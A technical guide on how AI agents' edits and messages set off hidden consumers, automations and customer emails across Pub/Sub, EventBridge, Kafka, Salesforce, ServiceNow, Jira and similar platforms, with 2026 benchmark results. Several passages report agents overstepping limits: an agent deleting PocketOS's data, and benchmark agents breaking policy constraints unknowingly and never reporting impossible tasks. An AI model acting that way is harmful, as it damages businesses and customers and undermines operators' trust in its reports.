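gcloud pubsub subscriptions list --project=PROJECT_ID
```

According to Google Cloud's *List subscriptions*, listing a Pub/Sub topic's subscriptions returns only their names. Listing a project's subscriptions returns more detail, including the web address to which Pub/Sub pushes messages, but it covers only that project, and a subscription can be in a different project from its topic. An agent should start with the topic's list and then look up the details in each project that appears in the subscription names, if it has access. When a subscription has no push address, programs collect the messages themselves, and the subscription's settings don't identify those programs.

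Google suggests the Pub/Sub Editor role for anyone who needs these lists. But Google Cloud's *Detach subscriptions* explains that this role also includes permission to detach a subscription from a topic, which stops the subscription from receiving messages. An administrator who wants an agent only to view the lists should create a custom role with the two listing permissions, `pubsub.topics.get` and `pubsub.subscriptions.list`.

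### Testing an event against EventBridge rules

On an event bus, the content of a message determines who receives it. With EventBridge, an agent can check who would receive a message before sending it. The agent first lists the rules on the bus. AWS notes in *ListRules* that the result doesn't include the rules' targets, so the agent has to request those separately for each rule. If the agent leaves out the name of the bus, EventBridge searches the default one, according to AWS's *ListTargetsByRule*, so the agent may get a normal-looking answer about the wrong bus.

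Suppose one rule starts an email about cheap products and has this pattern:

```json
{"source": ["shop.prices"],
 "detail": {"price": [{"numeric": ["<", 50]}]}}
```

The agent saves the pattern in one file and the event it expects to cause in another:

```json
{"id": "1", "account": "111122223333", "source": "shop.prices",
 "time": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z", "region": "eu-west-1",
 "resources": [], "detail-type": "PriceChanged",
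 "detail": {"price": 39}}
```

It then runs the test:

```
aws events test-event-pattern \
  --event-pattern file://pattern.json --event file://event.json
```

The result is `true`. With the mistaken price of 93 euros it would be `false`, so correcting the kettle's price triggers an email that the mistake did not.

The test is useful only if the event in the file has the same format as the real ones. If the shop's software names the field `newPrice` and the agent's invented event calls it something else, the result doesn't show whether the pattern would match a real event. A copy of an earlier event is a better starting point. AWS's *test-event-pattern* also warns that most AWS services treat a colon and a slash in resource names as the same character, but EventBridge matches them exactly. A pattern that looks right may therefore never match.

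Rules can also send events to other accounts. If a rule's target is a bus in another account, that account's rules determine what happens next, and the sender can't list them. EventBridge won't deliver the event to a third account if one of those rules forwards it there, but a function in the receiving account could still publish a new event with the same content. Since January 2025, rules have also been able to deliver directly to another account's services, such as a different team's SQS queue, according to AWS's *Amazon EventBridge announces direct delivery to cross-account targets* (2025). The agent can then see only the queue's address.

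Events from other accounts can also trigger rules written for internal use. A rule matches events from every account allowed to send to the bus unless its pattern names an account. If someone has connected the test bus to the production bus, an agent working in a test account can therefore trigger a production rule that emails real customers.

### Other evidence of who is reading

Where the messaging system's own list is incomplete, an agent or an engineer can look for consumers in other ways.

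| Evidence | What it can show | Consumers it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access logs | Accounts that subscribed or read, with times | Those active only before logging began, and any whose type of access the log leaves out |
| A separate credential for each consumer | Who may read, and in the logs, who did | Programs that borrow another program's credential, and administrators with access to everything |
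| A catalogue of AsyncAPI documents | Applications that declare which messages they receive | Applications whose teams never wrote a document or didn't update it |
| A short deliberate interruption | Users who notice and complain | Jobs that didn't run during it, and programs that fail without anyone noticing |

An answer on the forum AWS re:Post recommends finding a topic's users by searching CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity. If CloudTrail was off, the answer recommends turning it on and waiting a few hours or days, which is too long for an agent in the middle of a task. Even with CloudTrail on, consumers can be hard to find. SNS sends messages to its subscribers without a read request, so the only request to look for is the one that created the subscription, perhaps years ago. SQS consumers do make read requests, but CloudTrail records them only if an administrator has turned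 on data event logging.

Separate credentials are the most useful of the four because they also let an administrator block one consumer and leave the rest running. If five programs share a password, they appear in the logs as one reader, and nobody can block one of them without changing the password for all five.

AsyncAPI is an open format for describing applications that communicate by messages. An AsyncAPI document lists the channels an application uses, the structure of each message and whether the application sends or receives it. If every team keeps one, an agent can search them for a channel's name in seconds. The search can still miss consumers, because a document describes what its author intended, which may differ from what the application does, and an analyst's private script rarely has a document.

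In a "scream test", engineers deliberately block access to a channel for a short time and wait for complaints. On Kafka, the messages stay in the topic, so consumers can usually catch up afterwards. Detaching a Pub/Sub subscription is a poor way to run the test because it discards waiting messages. A short test can easily miss a consumer, since a job that runs for a moment once a day has only about a 1 per cent chance of falling within a random 15-minute interruption. The people affected may also be customers who don't complain about a missing email because they don't know they should have received one. Someone who can reverse the interruption should schedule it, and an agent shouldn't start one on its own.

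### At-least-once delivery, with numbers

Most messaging systems offer *at-least-once delivery*. Like webhook services that retry, they resend any message the consumer has not confirmed, so some messages arrive twice.

Suppose a Kafka consumer charges customers' cards, handling 40 payments a second at an average of 25 euros each. Kafka consumers record their position every five seconds by default. This one records offset 1,000 as the next message to read, charges the cards for messages 1,000 to 1,159 over the next four seconds, and then crashes. When it restarts, it reads from offset 1,000 again and repeats the 160 charges, taking another 4,000 euros from customers.

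The remedy is to make the operation *idempotent*, so that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting a price to 39 euros is idempotent, but adding 25 euros to a balance is not, because *n* deliveries of the same message raise the balance by 25*n* euros. A consumer can make payments idempotent by storing their IDs, as Stripe advises for webhooks. After the crash in the example, it would skip the payments whose IDs it had already stored.

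If the consumer crashes after charging a card but before storing the ID, it will charge the card again. If it stores the ID first, a crash may leave the customer uncharged. When the result is a database row, the consumer can save the row and its position in the topic in a single transaction, so that both succeed or neither does, as Apache Kafka's documentation recommends. A card charge happens at another company, outside that transaction, but the consumer can send the ID with the charge, and a payment company that supports this will return the first result instead of charging again. Kafka offers exactly-once processing, but this only covers messages that move between Kafka topics and can't undo an email that has already been sent.

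These checks don't help if an agent creates the duplicate. When a request times out, an agent may publish the same message again, and the system gives the second one a new ID. The consumer then treats them as two payments. To prevent this, the ID has to come from details of the business transaction, such as the invoice number and the instalment, and the agent has to reuse it when it retries. Even then, Amazon's FIFO queues, which keep messages in order, discard a repeat only if it arrives within five minutes.

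Slow processing can also cause repeats, even without a crash. By default, a Kafka consumer fetches up to 500 messages at a time, and if it goes 300 seconds without polling (requesting more messages), Kafka gives its partitions to another member of the group. Suppose the consumer sends an email for each message and each email takes one second. After 300 emails, the second member starts again from the first email. Red Hat's *Deduplicate incoming ingress Kafka messages* describes a production failure like this, in which a notifications program polled too slowly, lost its place in the group before saving its position and sent duplicates. An agent's bulk edit can expose the problem in a consumer that has worked for years, because ordinary traffic may never have filled a batch.

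### Replay and backfill

*Replay* means sending old events again, usually to repair the effects of a failure. *Backfill* means sending events for existing records to a program, such as a new fraud detector, that hasn't processed them. In both cases, a consumer that sends emails or takes payments may treat last month's orders as new.

EventBridge can archive events, indefinitely by default, and later replay those from a chosen period to the same bus. Unless the operator selects particular rules, the replay goes to every rule on the bus except those that other AWS services manage. A runbook from the UK's Office of the Public Guardian notes that "All rules" is the default in the console and suggests creating a rule for the exact type of event needed. The operator must then select that rule to limit the replay to it.

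EventBridge adds a field called `replay-name` to each replayed event. The team that owns an email rule can exclude replays by adding this condition to its pattern:

```json
{"replay-name": [{"exists": false}]}
```

The archive also contains mistaken events, so if the kettle's price was wrong for 20 seconds, a replay sends both prices, 93 and 39. AWS's *Archiving and replaying events in Amazon EventBridge* warns that events may not be replayed in their original order, because EventBridge replays them in one-minute intervals. The wrong price may then arrive last. An operator can cancel a running replay but can't recall the messages it has already sent.

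On Kafka, an operator replays messages to one consumer group by moving that group's offset back, which the tool allows only while the group has no active members. A small configuration change can also cause a replay. A consumer's group name is often a line in a settings file. If an agent renames `order-mail` to `order-emails` to match the other services, Kafka treats it as a new group with no recorded position. By default, the new group starts at the latest message and skips any that arrived during the restart. With the setting `earliest`, it starts at the oldest message Kafka still holds. At 20,000 orders a day and seven days' storage, the consumer would then send 140,000 confirmation emails.

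Companies have reported several incidents of this kind:

| Company | What happened | Reported extent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gevme (2024), event software | After a security patch, Kafka sent old emails to the mailing system again, which delayed new ones | 20 to 25 June 2024 |
| Mindtickle, staff training | During an incident in which engineers reset offsets, old "module completed" emails went out | One group of data processors affected |
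| PagerDuty (2025), alerts for engineers | As Kafka recovered from a failure, some customers may have received late alerts and duplicate webhooks | Some customers in the US regions, 28 August 2025 |
| Cycode, code security | During a Kafka migration, old events ran alongside new ones and may have left records with outdated statuses | A small number of customers |

Gevme responded with stricter checks for duplicates. Mindtickle planned a cut-off date for email notifications and a check for emails already sent. The cut-off date is simple and would prevent most of the damage from a long replay, but it would also block late emails that customers still need after a real outage.

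Cycode's problem is harder to prevent, because setting a status is already idempotent. An old message can set a security finding back to "open" after a newer one has set it to "fixed", and storing message IDs won't help if the consumer never stored the old message's ID. The consumer has to use timestamps, as with Shopify's retries, or version numbers to identify and discard stale messages.

An unrelated change can also break a check for duplicates. Fluid Attacks' *Duplicate reports of automatic events* (2024) describes how the security company's platform began creating duplicate reports for at least 16 groups. Someone had changed the email address its scheduler used, and the validation no longer worked properly. A manager noticed 2.8 days later, and the repair took another 3.8 hours. An agent asked to tidy up service accounts could easily make the same change.

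Separate messages can trigger the same action repeatedly. Twilio's *Billing Incident Post-Mortem* describes an old outage in which the communications company's billing system had set all balances to zero and couldn't update them. For customers with automatic recharging on, each paid call or text message then triggered another attempt to top up the balance from their credit card. Each event was new, so a check for repeated IDs would have let them all through. A daily limit on recharges per customer would have caught the problem.

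Counting results can also detect a problem when nobody has found the cause. Duke (2025), in *Public postmortem*, describes duplicate emails at the newsletter service Buttondown, caused by a bug in its rate limiter rather than a replay. One alert was for a person receiving the same email more than once, and another was for an email with far more delivery events than subscribers. The duplicates affected five newsletters and lasted eight minutes, after which Buttondown paused all sending for 13 minutes.

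## Record edits that start automations and notify customers

A business platform working as its owners intended can send as many unwanted emails as a replay or a crashed consumer, because notifying people of changes is one of the main uses of record automations. An agent that tidies a customer list, closes old support tickets or moves tasks between projects can start several automations with each save.

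Suppose the online shop keeps its customer records in Salesforce, a platform for sales and customer service, and an employee asks an agent to make the country names consistent. The agent starts with one record and changes the country in the delivery address from "UK" to "United Kingdom". The shop's fraud team has already built a flow, an automation that staff assemble from ready-made steps. If the delivery address changes while a customer has an open order, the flow emails the customer a warning that asks them to call if they didn't request the change. The flow only compares the old text with the new, so it treats the different spelling as a change of address.

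### One save in Salesforce

Salesforce's *Triggers and Order of Execution* lists 20 steps for each save.

| Steps | What Salesforce does | What happens to the shop's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Loads the record and replaces the old value | The country becomes "United Kingdom" |
| 3–4 | Runs flows set to run before the save, then custom code | A flow fills in the sales region from the country |
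| 5–6 | Applies validation rules and looks for duplicates | Either check could still block the edit |
| 7–8 | Saves the record provisionally and runs more custom code | Nothing more |
| 9–13 | Runs assignment, auto-response, workflow and escalation rules, then some older automations | Nothing, because the shop has none |
| 14 | Runs flows set to run after the save | The fraud team's flow prepares its warning |
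| 15–18 | Applies service terms, recalculates totals on related records and updates sharing | Nothing more |
| 19 | Commits all the changes, which makes them final | The new country and region are now permanent |
| 20 | Sends email and starts background work | The customer receives the warning |

The agent asked for one change, but its update also changed the sales region and triggered an email. Salesforce's API response to an ordinary update doesn't show either of these effects. Salesforce sends email after it commits the save, so an error that cancels the save at an earlier step also prevents the email. Once the save has succeeded, it's too late to stop an immediate email.

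One save can also lead to others. If a flow edits a second record, that record goes through the save procedure. So does a parent record when Salesforce recalculates a total on it, and then the parent's own parent if that also has a total. When a workflow rule changes a field, Salesforce runs the custom code again but not the custom validation rules. The workflow rule can therefore store a value that Salesforce would have rejected if the agent had entered it.

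Employees who use the standard edit page get some checks that an agent using the API does not. The browser limits certain menus to choices that fit the other fields, and Salesforce enforces the page's list of required fields. An agent can save a record without one of those fields, and the flows then run on incomplete data and are likely to produce errors such as an email that begins "Dear ,".

### ServiceNow, Zendesk, HubSpot and Zapier

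ServiceNow runs scripts called business rules before and after it writes to the database. Each rule has an order number, and the ones below 1,000 run first. According to ServiceNow's *Precedence between data lookup, assignment, and business rules* (2025), the engine that starts flows and the step that handles email notifications both run between the after-write rules numbered below 1,000 and the remaining after-write rules. Any field correction made by those remaining rules therefore comes after the notification step. An agent that reads the record a minute later may see the right value and have no reason to suspect that an email went out with the wrong one.

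ServiceNow's *General guidelines for Workflow Studio flows, subflows, and actions* (2025) explains that flows run in the background by default, so the agent may get its success message before a flow finishes. If several flows on one table have the same filter, nobody can predict the order in which they will run. A flow can also run as the system user, or with roles that the person who started it doesn't have. Like the email automation in the kettle example, it can then do things that the agent's account can't.

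In Zendesk, a help desk for customer support, triggers run when someone creates or updates a ticket, while automations run hourly and look for tickets that have been in some state for a set time. One common automation sends a satisfaction survey a day after staff mark a ticket as solved. If an AI agent marks 300 forgotten tickets as solved on Monday, 300 customers may be asked on Tuesday to rate an answer they never received. The delay gives employees a day to turn the survey off.

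In HubSpot, a marketing platform, a workflow *enrols* each contact who meets its conditions. By default it enrols a contact only once, but its owner can allow re-enrolment. If an agent marks someone as a customer by mistake and changes it back an hour later, a workflow that welcomes new customers will already have emailed them. When they really become a customer, they will receive no welcome email if re-enrolment is off and a second one if it is on.

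Zapier connects applications, for example by adding each new Salesforce contact to a mailing list that sends a welcome email. Some triggers run instantly when the other application sends a webhook. Others poll for recent records every few minutes, depending on the customer's plan. If an agent corrects a mistake between two polls, a polling trigger may never pick up the wrong value. To detect new records, Zapier keeps a list of the IDs it has already handled and ignores records with those IDs. If an agent fixes a bad import by deleting 200 contacts and creating them again, the contacts get new IDs, so all 200 may receive another welcome email.

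### The arithmetic of a bulk edit

A rough estimate of the messages from a bulk edit is a product of four numbers:

messages = records changed × share that meet the conditions × automations per record × recipients per automation

These figures are invented for illustration. The agent finds "UK" on 8,000 records, and 15 per cent of those customers have an open order. Two flows react to a new address on those records. One notifies the customer and a second contact on the account, and the other notifies the account manager, for an average of 1.5 recipients per flow.

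8,000 × 0.15 × 2 × 1.5 = 3,600

The product works here because both flows have the same condition. When conditions differ, it's better to add up the automations separately:

M = N × (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …)

N is the number of records, and each automation has its own share *s* and number of recipients *r*. If the account manager's flow runs for every new address, even without an open order, the total is 8,000 × (0.15 × 2 + 1 × 1), or 10,400. Using the average share, 57.5 per cent, in the first formula would give 13,800, about a third too many.

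A small trial can miss the problem. If the agent edits ten random records first, there is about a 20 per cent chance (0.85¹⁰) that none has an open order. A query for customers with open orders is more reliable and sends no messages. With the original two flows, the agent can also use the results to edit the 6,800 records without open orders, which emails no one, and ask the fraud team about the other 1,200.

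Retries may add to the total. Suppose the connection fails after 5,000 records and the agent starts again from the beginning. A flow that checks whether the address has changed ignores the second write, because the country is already correct. But if the fraud team set its flow to run on every save that meets the conditions, 750 customers and their second contacts get another warning, which adds 1,500 emails. Salesforce's custom code can also run more than once for a single request. If the request allows some records to succeed when others fail, the code runs on the first attempt and again on later ones.

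The platforms make large edits easy. In Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking projects and support requests, a single request can change up to 200 fields on 1,000 issues (tasks or tickets), according to Atlassian's *Issue bulk operations*. Jira accepts five such requests at a time across all users, so an agent could have edits to 5,000 issues under way before any customer replies to complain.

### Restored records and sent messages

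In April 2026, an agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use to manage bookings. Euronews (2026) reports that these businesses temporarily lost access to customer records and that three months of reservations seemed to be gone. Two days later, PocketOS confirmed that it had recovered the data.

Nobody can recall a sent email or a delivered webhook, so the shop can only send a second email explaining the first. By the time someone there notices the warnings, customers may have changed their passwords, cancelled their cards or called the support line.

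Undoing the edit may make things worse. If the agent changes 8,000 records back to "UK", each change counts as another new address, so the fraud team's flow sends the warnings again. Restoring the whole database from a backup usually avoids this, because the platform doesn't process each record as a new save, but the restore also discards every genuine change made since the backup. For a cosmetic error like this one, leaving the records alone is probably best.

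### Finding the automations attached to a field

An agent has to search first for automations on the type of record it plans to edit, and then for those that react to the particular field. In Salesforce, the Flow Trigger Explorer page shows the flows that run when someone saves a given type of record. Custom code and workflow rules have their own pages. All of these pages are in the setup area, which ordinary users normally can't open. For fields that the company added itself, a "Where is this used?" button lists the places that refer to them. The button doesn't cover standard fields such as country, so someone has to open each flow and read its conditions.

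ServiceNow keeps its business rules in a table that an account with the right role can query:

```
GET /api/now/table/sys_script
    ?sysparm_query=active=true^collectionINincident,task
```

The `collection` column contains the table each rule applies to. The query includes `task` because incidents are a kind of task in ServiceNow, so rules for tasks also apply to them. Flows are stored elsewhere, and ServiceNow's *Saved flow triggers* explains that an author can limit a flow's trigger to one table or extend it to the tables based on it. An agent that searches only for flows on `incident` will miss a flow on `task` that runs for every incident. Records of past runs may not help much either, because ServiceNow turns off detailed flow reporting by default and an investigator has to rely on the system's log files.

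Microsoft's Dynamics 365 stores its records in a database called Dataverse, where custom code runs as plug-ins and staff build flows with Power Automate. Microsoft's *Bypass custom Dataverse logic* gives a query that lists the custom plug-in steps for a given table and operation. For flows, Microsoft's *Bypass Power Automate Flows* points to a table called `CallbackRegistration`, which contains each flow's owner, scope and triggering operations. The operations are stored as numeric codes. Code 3 means "modified", but codes 4, 6 and 7 are combinations that also include modifications, so an agent that searches only for 3 before an edit will miss flows with those codes. Microsoft warns that the table may not show exactly which flows a particular change would start, but it does identify the owners to ask.

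Zendesk lets a caller sort its list of triggers by how often they ran in the past hour, day or week, a feature the others could usefully copy. After a colleague edits a similar ticket, the agent can see which triggers have run often recently, but not which ticket started them. Zendesk lists time-based automations separately.

In Jira, a notification scheme determines who receives email about which events. According to Atlassian, a request for the schemes returns only those the account has permission to view, and an account that can view none gets an empty list with a success code, as with some lists of webhooks.

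Flows that belong to other teams can be missing from these lists for the same reason. A vendor's add-on may also list an automation but hide its steps. Outside connectors are even harder to find. Zapier usually signs in with an employee's credentials, so its polling looks like an employee reading records. The automation is in the Zapier account of whoever built it, perhaps a contractor who has since left. As with webhooks, a list of applications with access at least shows whether Zapier is connected.

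### Writes that suppress automations

Most platforms offer a way to save records without setting off everything a save normally triggers. These options are meant mainly for data migrations and other bulk work, and each skips something different.

| Method | What it stops | What can still run | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ServiceNow, `setWorkflow(false)` | Most business rules, notifications and audit entries | Flows, by default | Authors of server scripts |
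| Zendesk, ticket import | Triggers and copied-in users' notifications for the new ticket | Both, from the next update | Administrators |
| Dataverse, `BypassBusinessLogicExecution` | Custom plug-ins and workflows | Microsoft's own logic and Power Automate flows | System administrators, by default |
| Dataverse, `SuppressCallbackRegistrationExpanderJob` | Power Automate flows | Plug-ins | Anyone who can make the edit |
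| Jira, `notifyUsers=false` | Email about an edit | Issue history, webhooks and automation rules | Jira and project administrators |

ServiceNow's `setWorkflow(false)` is the least suitable method for avoiding customer emails. ServiceNow confirms that business rules ignore writes made with it, and according to the official description quoted in *What is the use of setWorkFlow(false)?* (2018), it also switches off script engines and auditing. But Ravi Chandra_K, in the community article *setWorkflow(false)* (December 2024), finds that flows still run by default and that the method doesn't stop asynchronous business rules. Users in an earlier discussion had reported different results. A system property has controlled this behaviour, but Ravi Chandra_K couldn't find it in the latest version and suspects that ServiceNow has made the setting permanent. If an agent uses the method, its edit could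 therefore leave no audit entry while a flow still emails the customer, so it is worth trying on a test copy before relying on it.

In *Is it possible to capture audit history* (2018), a developer describes two tables whose rules updated each other. The team used `setWorkflow(false)` to stop the rules from triggering each other, and lost the audit history for the changed fields. If a customer later disputes one of those changes, the company can't show who made it or when.

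Zendesk's *Ticket Import* describes a request that brings in tickets from an older system, up to 100 at a time, but can't edit existing ones. The request only postpones triggers, which resume when someone next updates an imported ticket. Zendesk's service targets and performance figures don't work properly for these tickets, so the company recommends tagging them and leaving them out of reports. The agent should add the tag during the import. If it imports 5,000 open tickets and tags them afterward, the tagging counts as an update and can start the triggers on all of them.

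On Dataverse, the broad bypass can skip checks that the company's own developers wrote, and it also skips logic in products bought from other vendors. If the shop's tax software is one of these products, a bulk edit could leave thousands of orders with the old tax rate. Microsoft recommends the broad bypass for data already known to meet the organisation's requirements. It also offers a narrower version that skips only the plug-in steps a caller names. The default limit is three steps, and Microsoft recommends keeping it to ten or fewer. The narrower version is better when one plug-in sends the unwanted email and the rest check the data.

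Skipping Power Automate flows requires no special privilege. The flows' owners are not notified, so Microsoft advises callers to tell them. If an agent corrects a customer's street but skips the flow that sends new addresses to the courier, the parcel will go to the old address even though the customer's record is correct. Skipping flows also applies only to the caller's own request. If a plug-in reacts to the edit by changing a second record, flows on that record still run, and one of them may email the customer. Microsoft recommends skipping flows only for performance problems caused by very large queues, typically above 50,000 jobs, so suppressing notifications is not its intended use.

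Jira's switch does the least damage because it affects only email. Atlassian says the change still appears in the issue's history and webhooks still fire, so a chat tool or customer portal connected by webhook may announce the edit anyway. In *Block Automation Rule execution on REST API Request*, a developer looked for a similar switch for automation rules and didn't find one.

Turning off notifications also requires administrator rights over Jira or the project. Without them, a bulk request may fail with an error, and a single edit may go through and still send the emails. In the service-desk version, human service agents can make bulk edits by default but can't turn off the notifications. An AI agent with few permissions, which security advice normally favours, may therefore send more email than one with administrator rights. The safest arrangement is for the agent to prepare the edit and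 an administrator to run it with notifications off.

When no switch turns off notifications for an operation, an administrator can stop outgoing mail altogether. Atlassian's *Editing multiple issues at the same time* suggests this for bulk changes that would email customers, such as changes to comments, and reminds the administrator to turn mail back on afterwards. While mail is off, customers with urgent problems don't receive replies by email either.

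### Reported mass notifications

Published accounts of an AI agent emailing customers in bulk through an ordinary record edit are very hard to find. Press reports of agent incidents mostly involve deleted data or outages, as at PocketOS. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes another incident, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly disrupted a cost-analysis system for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the disruption to a misconfigured role and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual change.

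The lack of cases is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. A company that sends 3,000 mistaken emails can apologise to the recipients and has little reason to publish a report. If the agent worked through an employee's account, the platform's log may attribute the edit to that employee, and nobody outside the team will learn that an agent made it.

More evidence comes from people using scripts and bulk tools, although much of it is complaints. One Jira user asked for the email switch because maintenance through the API was "almost impossible" with so many emails going out, and Atlassian eventually added it for edits. Atlassian's *Issues* lists `notifyUsers` as a parameter for editing an issue but not for creating one. There is a separate request on Atlassian's tracker for the same switch on new issues, so that administrators can create them in bulk without flooding inboxes. Monikha (2025),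 in *Forge issue creation triggers emails even with notifyUsers=false*, reported in December that an app was still sending email about new issues although its requests included the switch. Monikha's team had already ruled out automation rules and custom notifications.

An agent could easily make the same mistake, because the parameter is valid for edits and Jira accepted the requests. Even choosing the right option may not prevent the emails. Atlassian's *Jira bulk operation is incorrectly triggering notification events* describes a bug in which any bulk edit that includes the Parent field sends email even if the user has turned notifications off. An agent that moves 1,000 tasks under a new parent could therefore email everyone who watches them, even if it follows the instructions exactly.

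## How well AI agents foresee hidden effects

An agent can look up the automations attached to a field before editing it. If it doesn't, or doesn't have permission to view them, it has to guess what the edit will set off. Three linked studies from 2026 measured how well language models predict what ServiceNow will do after an edit. In the first, by Gupta and colleagues, agents worked from success messages or audit logs. The later two let agents read the business rules or work them out by experiment.

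### Two assignments and a falling clearance

Invented numbers make Gupta and colleagues' example of the lost equipment easier to follow. A user with clearance 3 has items A and B, which require clearance 1, and item C, which requires clearance 2. A manager asks an agent to assign the user two more items, D and E, which both require clearance 3. Company policy forbids giving anyone an item above their clearance.

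| Step | What the agent sees | User's items | User's clearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the task | The user's record | A, B, C | 3 |
| The agent assigns D | Success | A, B, C, D | 3 |
| A workflow finds more than three items and lowers the clearance | Nothing | A, B, C, D | 2 |
| Another workflow removes items above the new clearance | Nothing | A, B, C | 2 |
| The agent assigns E | Success | A, B, C, E | 2 |
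| Both workflows run again | Nothing | A, B | 1 |

Both assignments were within the policy when the agent read the user's record. By the time it assigned E, the user's clearance was too low, so the agent broke the policy without knowing it. The user also ended up without C or either new item. Reading the record again between the two assignments would have revealed the problem.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 50 tasks of this kind, five versions of each of ten templates, with an average of 13 actions per task. The other 184 tasks in their benchmark test prediction and diagnosis. They gave each of the 50 tasks two scores. *G* is 1 if the agent reached the goal or correctly reported that the task was impossible, and *V* is 1 if the agent broke any constraint along the way.

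task success = average of *G*

success under constraint = average of *G* × (1 − *V*)

| Model | Task success, tool responses only | Under constraint, tool responses only | Task success, with audit logs | Under constraint, with audit logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

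Each task is worth two percentage points. Given only tool responses, GPT-5.1 completed 11 tasks but broke a constraint in 10 of them. A company that checked only for task completion would have counted all 11 as successes.

The near-zero scores are partly unfair, because a new employee who had never heard of the clearance workflow wouldn't have foreseen it either. The scores with audit logs are better evidence of weak reasoning, because the logs contained every relevant change and the best model still failed 70 per cent of the tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that agents lost track of users and records that had changed several times, and generally didn't try to undo a violation. No model correctly identified the impossible tasks, although agents had been told to report them. The logs also roughly doubled Sonnet 4.5's cost, from $1.79 to $3.60 a task.

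In a separate test, models read 50 recorded sequences of actions and had to name the broken constraint and the action that broke it. They got 4 to 6 per cent right from tool responses and 24 to 42 per cent with the logs. When a sequence contained only one violation, the logs raised accuracy to between 70 and 80 per cent, so models can often explain a single hidden effect afterwards if they have a record of it. They did much worse on sequences with several violations, which were about twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens (pieces of text).

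### Predicting each changed field

Gupta and colleagues also had models predict the log entries that an action would produce. The models received the table structures, descriptions of the tools and a few examples, but not the rules. This is a lot to ask, since one incident update in the paper produced 88 log entries across four tables. If *P* is the set of changes a model predicts and *A* is the set that actually occurs, the score is

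overlap = |*P* ∩ *A*| / |*P* ∪ *A*|

Researchers score these predictions by intersection over union, which is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of different changes in the predicted and actual sets combined. A prediction counts as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value are all correct. Suppose an edit causes five changes, and a model predicts four, of which three are right. The two sets contain six different changes, so the score is 3/6, or 50 per cent. A missed change and an invented one lower the score in similar ways, although a missed one usually does more harm.

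GPT-5.1 averaged 18 per cent overlap, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22 per cent. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 predicted far too few changes. All three models did best on user accounts, where overlap was above 50 per cent, and did poorly on knowledge-base articles and catalogue items.

### Configuration as an input

Gupta and colleagues concluded that agents should learn how each system behaves. In May 2026, a team from ServiceNow and the Montreal research institute Mila questioned whether they need to. Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, describe the next state of a platform as

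*s*′ ~ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *c*)

The formula gives the probability of each possible next state *s*′. Here *s* is the current contents of the records, *a* is the agent's action and *c* is the configuration, which includes one customer's business rules, workflows, approval policies and access rules. A model that learns only from past changes has to learn *c* indirectly, and what it has learned goes out of date when an administrator edits a rule. But on a business platform *c* is also stored as ordinary records, so an agent with permission can read it.

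The team's benchmark, CascadeBench, runs on a live ServiceNow system with invented tables, so a model can't answer from its memory of the standard ones. In each example, one edit triggers three to seven rules. The researchers tested models without the rules, with the relevant rules in the prompt, and as "discovery agents". A discovery agent can query the live system for up to 15 rounds, for instance to read its rules and records, but never makes the edit itself.

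| Model | Without the rules | Reading them from the live system | With the rules supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |

Reading the rules closed about 70 per cent of the gap between having no rules and having all of them. It also helped on Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, where Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 32 to 44 per cent for single actions and from 12 to 19 per cent for five-action sequences, the longest in the benchmark.

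A 40 per cent overlap between predicted and actual changes is poor, given that the prompt included every relevant rule. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues examined one case in which marking an invoice as matched set off six rules and changed 44 fields. The model predicted 22 changes and got 15 right. It found 12 of the 16 changes made by the first two rules, but only 3 of the 28 made by the other four. It tended to miss new records that a rule created, and when a rule looped through several records, it predicted a change to only one.

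This weakness matters for emails and payments because they often come at the end of a chain. In the invoice case, the changes the model missed included the creation of a payment. An agent may do better if it traces one rule at a time and searches for what each new change would trigger, instead of predicting the whole result at once.

Models are better at predicting which fields will change than what values they will have. When the same four models were given the rules and scored only on the table and field, they got between 58 and 62 per cent. That is often enough for an agent to know which records to check.

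### What fine-tuning kept and lost

Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues also tried the learning approach. They recorded 27,243 changes in 64 simulated companies and fine-tuned (further trained) three open-weight models on these examples. On test cases similar to the training data, Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6 per cent and Qwen-3.6-27B scored 82.0 per cent. On CascadeBench's unfamiliar tables and rules, both scored about 40 per cent, only a few points above the same models without the extra training.

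The prompt included the rules in both tests, so missing information doesn't explain the drop. The models had apparently learned the habits of the companies they trained on more than the general skill of tracing rules. The third model, Qwen-3.5-27B, improved with training, from 40.4 to 50.9 on CascadeBench. It is hard to tell from three models when to expect such a gain.

Small models may also fail to use information that is available to them. The fine-tuned Gemma scored 12.5 per cent as a discovery agent, compared with 12.2 per cent without the rules, because it used the query tool unreliably.

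### Guessing a hidden rule and testing it

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo et al., 2026) describes an agent that finds rules by experiment. The system, E-LEDGER, is a *harness*, the software that manages a language model's tools and memory. It checks each proposed action against company policies written as code, then allows the action, requests more evidence or blocks it. It also keeps a ledger of the records' current state and any hidden rules it has confirmed.

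The ledger starts with no hidden rules. A method called WorldAbduct adds them in four steps:

1. An agent attempts training tasks and predicts the result of each action.
2. Another agent looks for surprises, such as a field that changed without explanation, and guesses a rule that would account for them.
3. A testing agent tries out the guess in a fresh copy of the system. It has up to 50 actions and can revise the guess as it goes.
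4. If the evidence supports the rule, the harness stores the action, the conditions and the effect.

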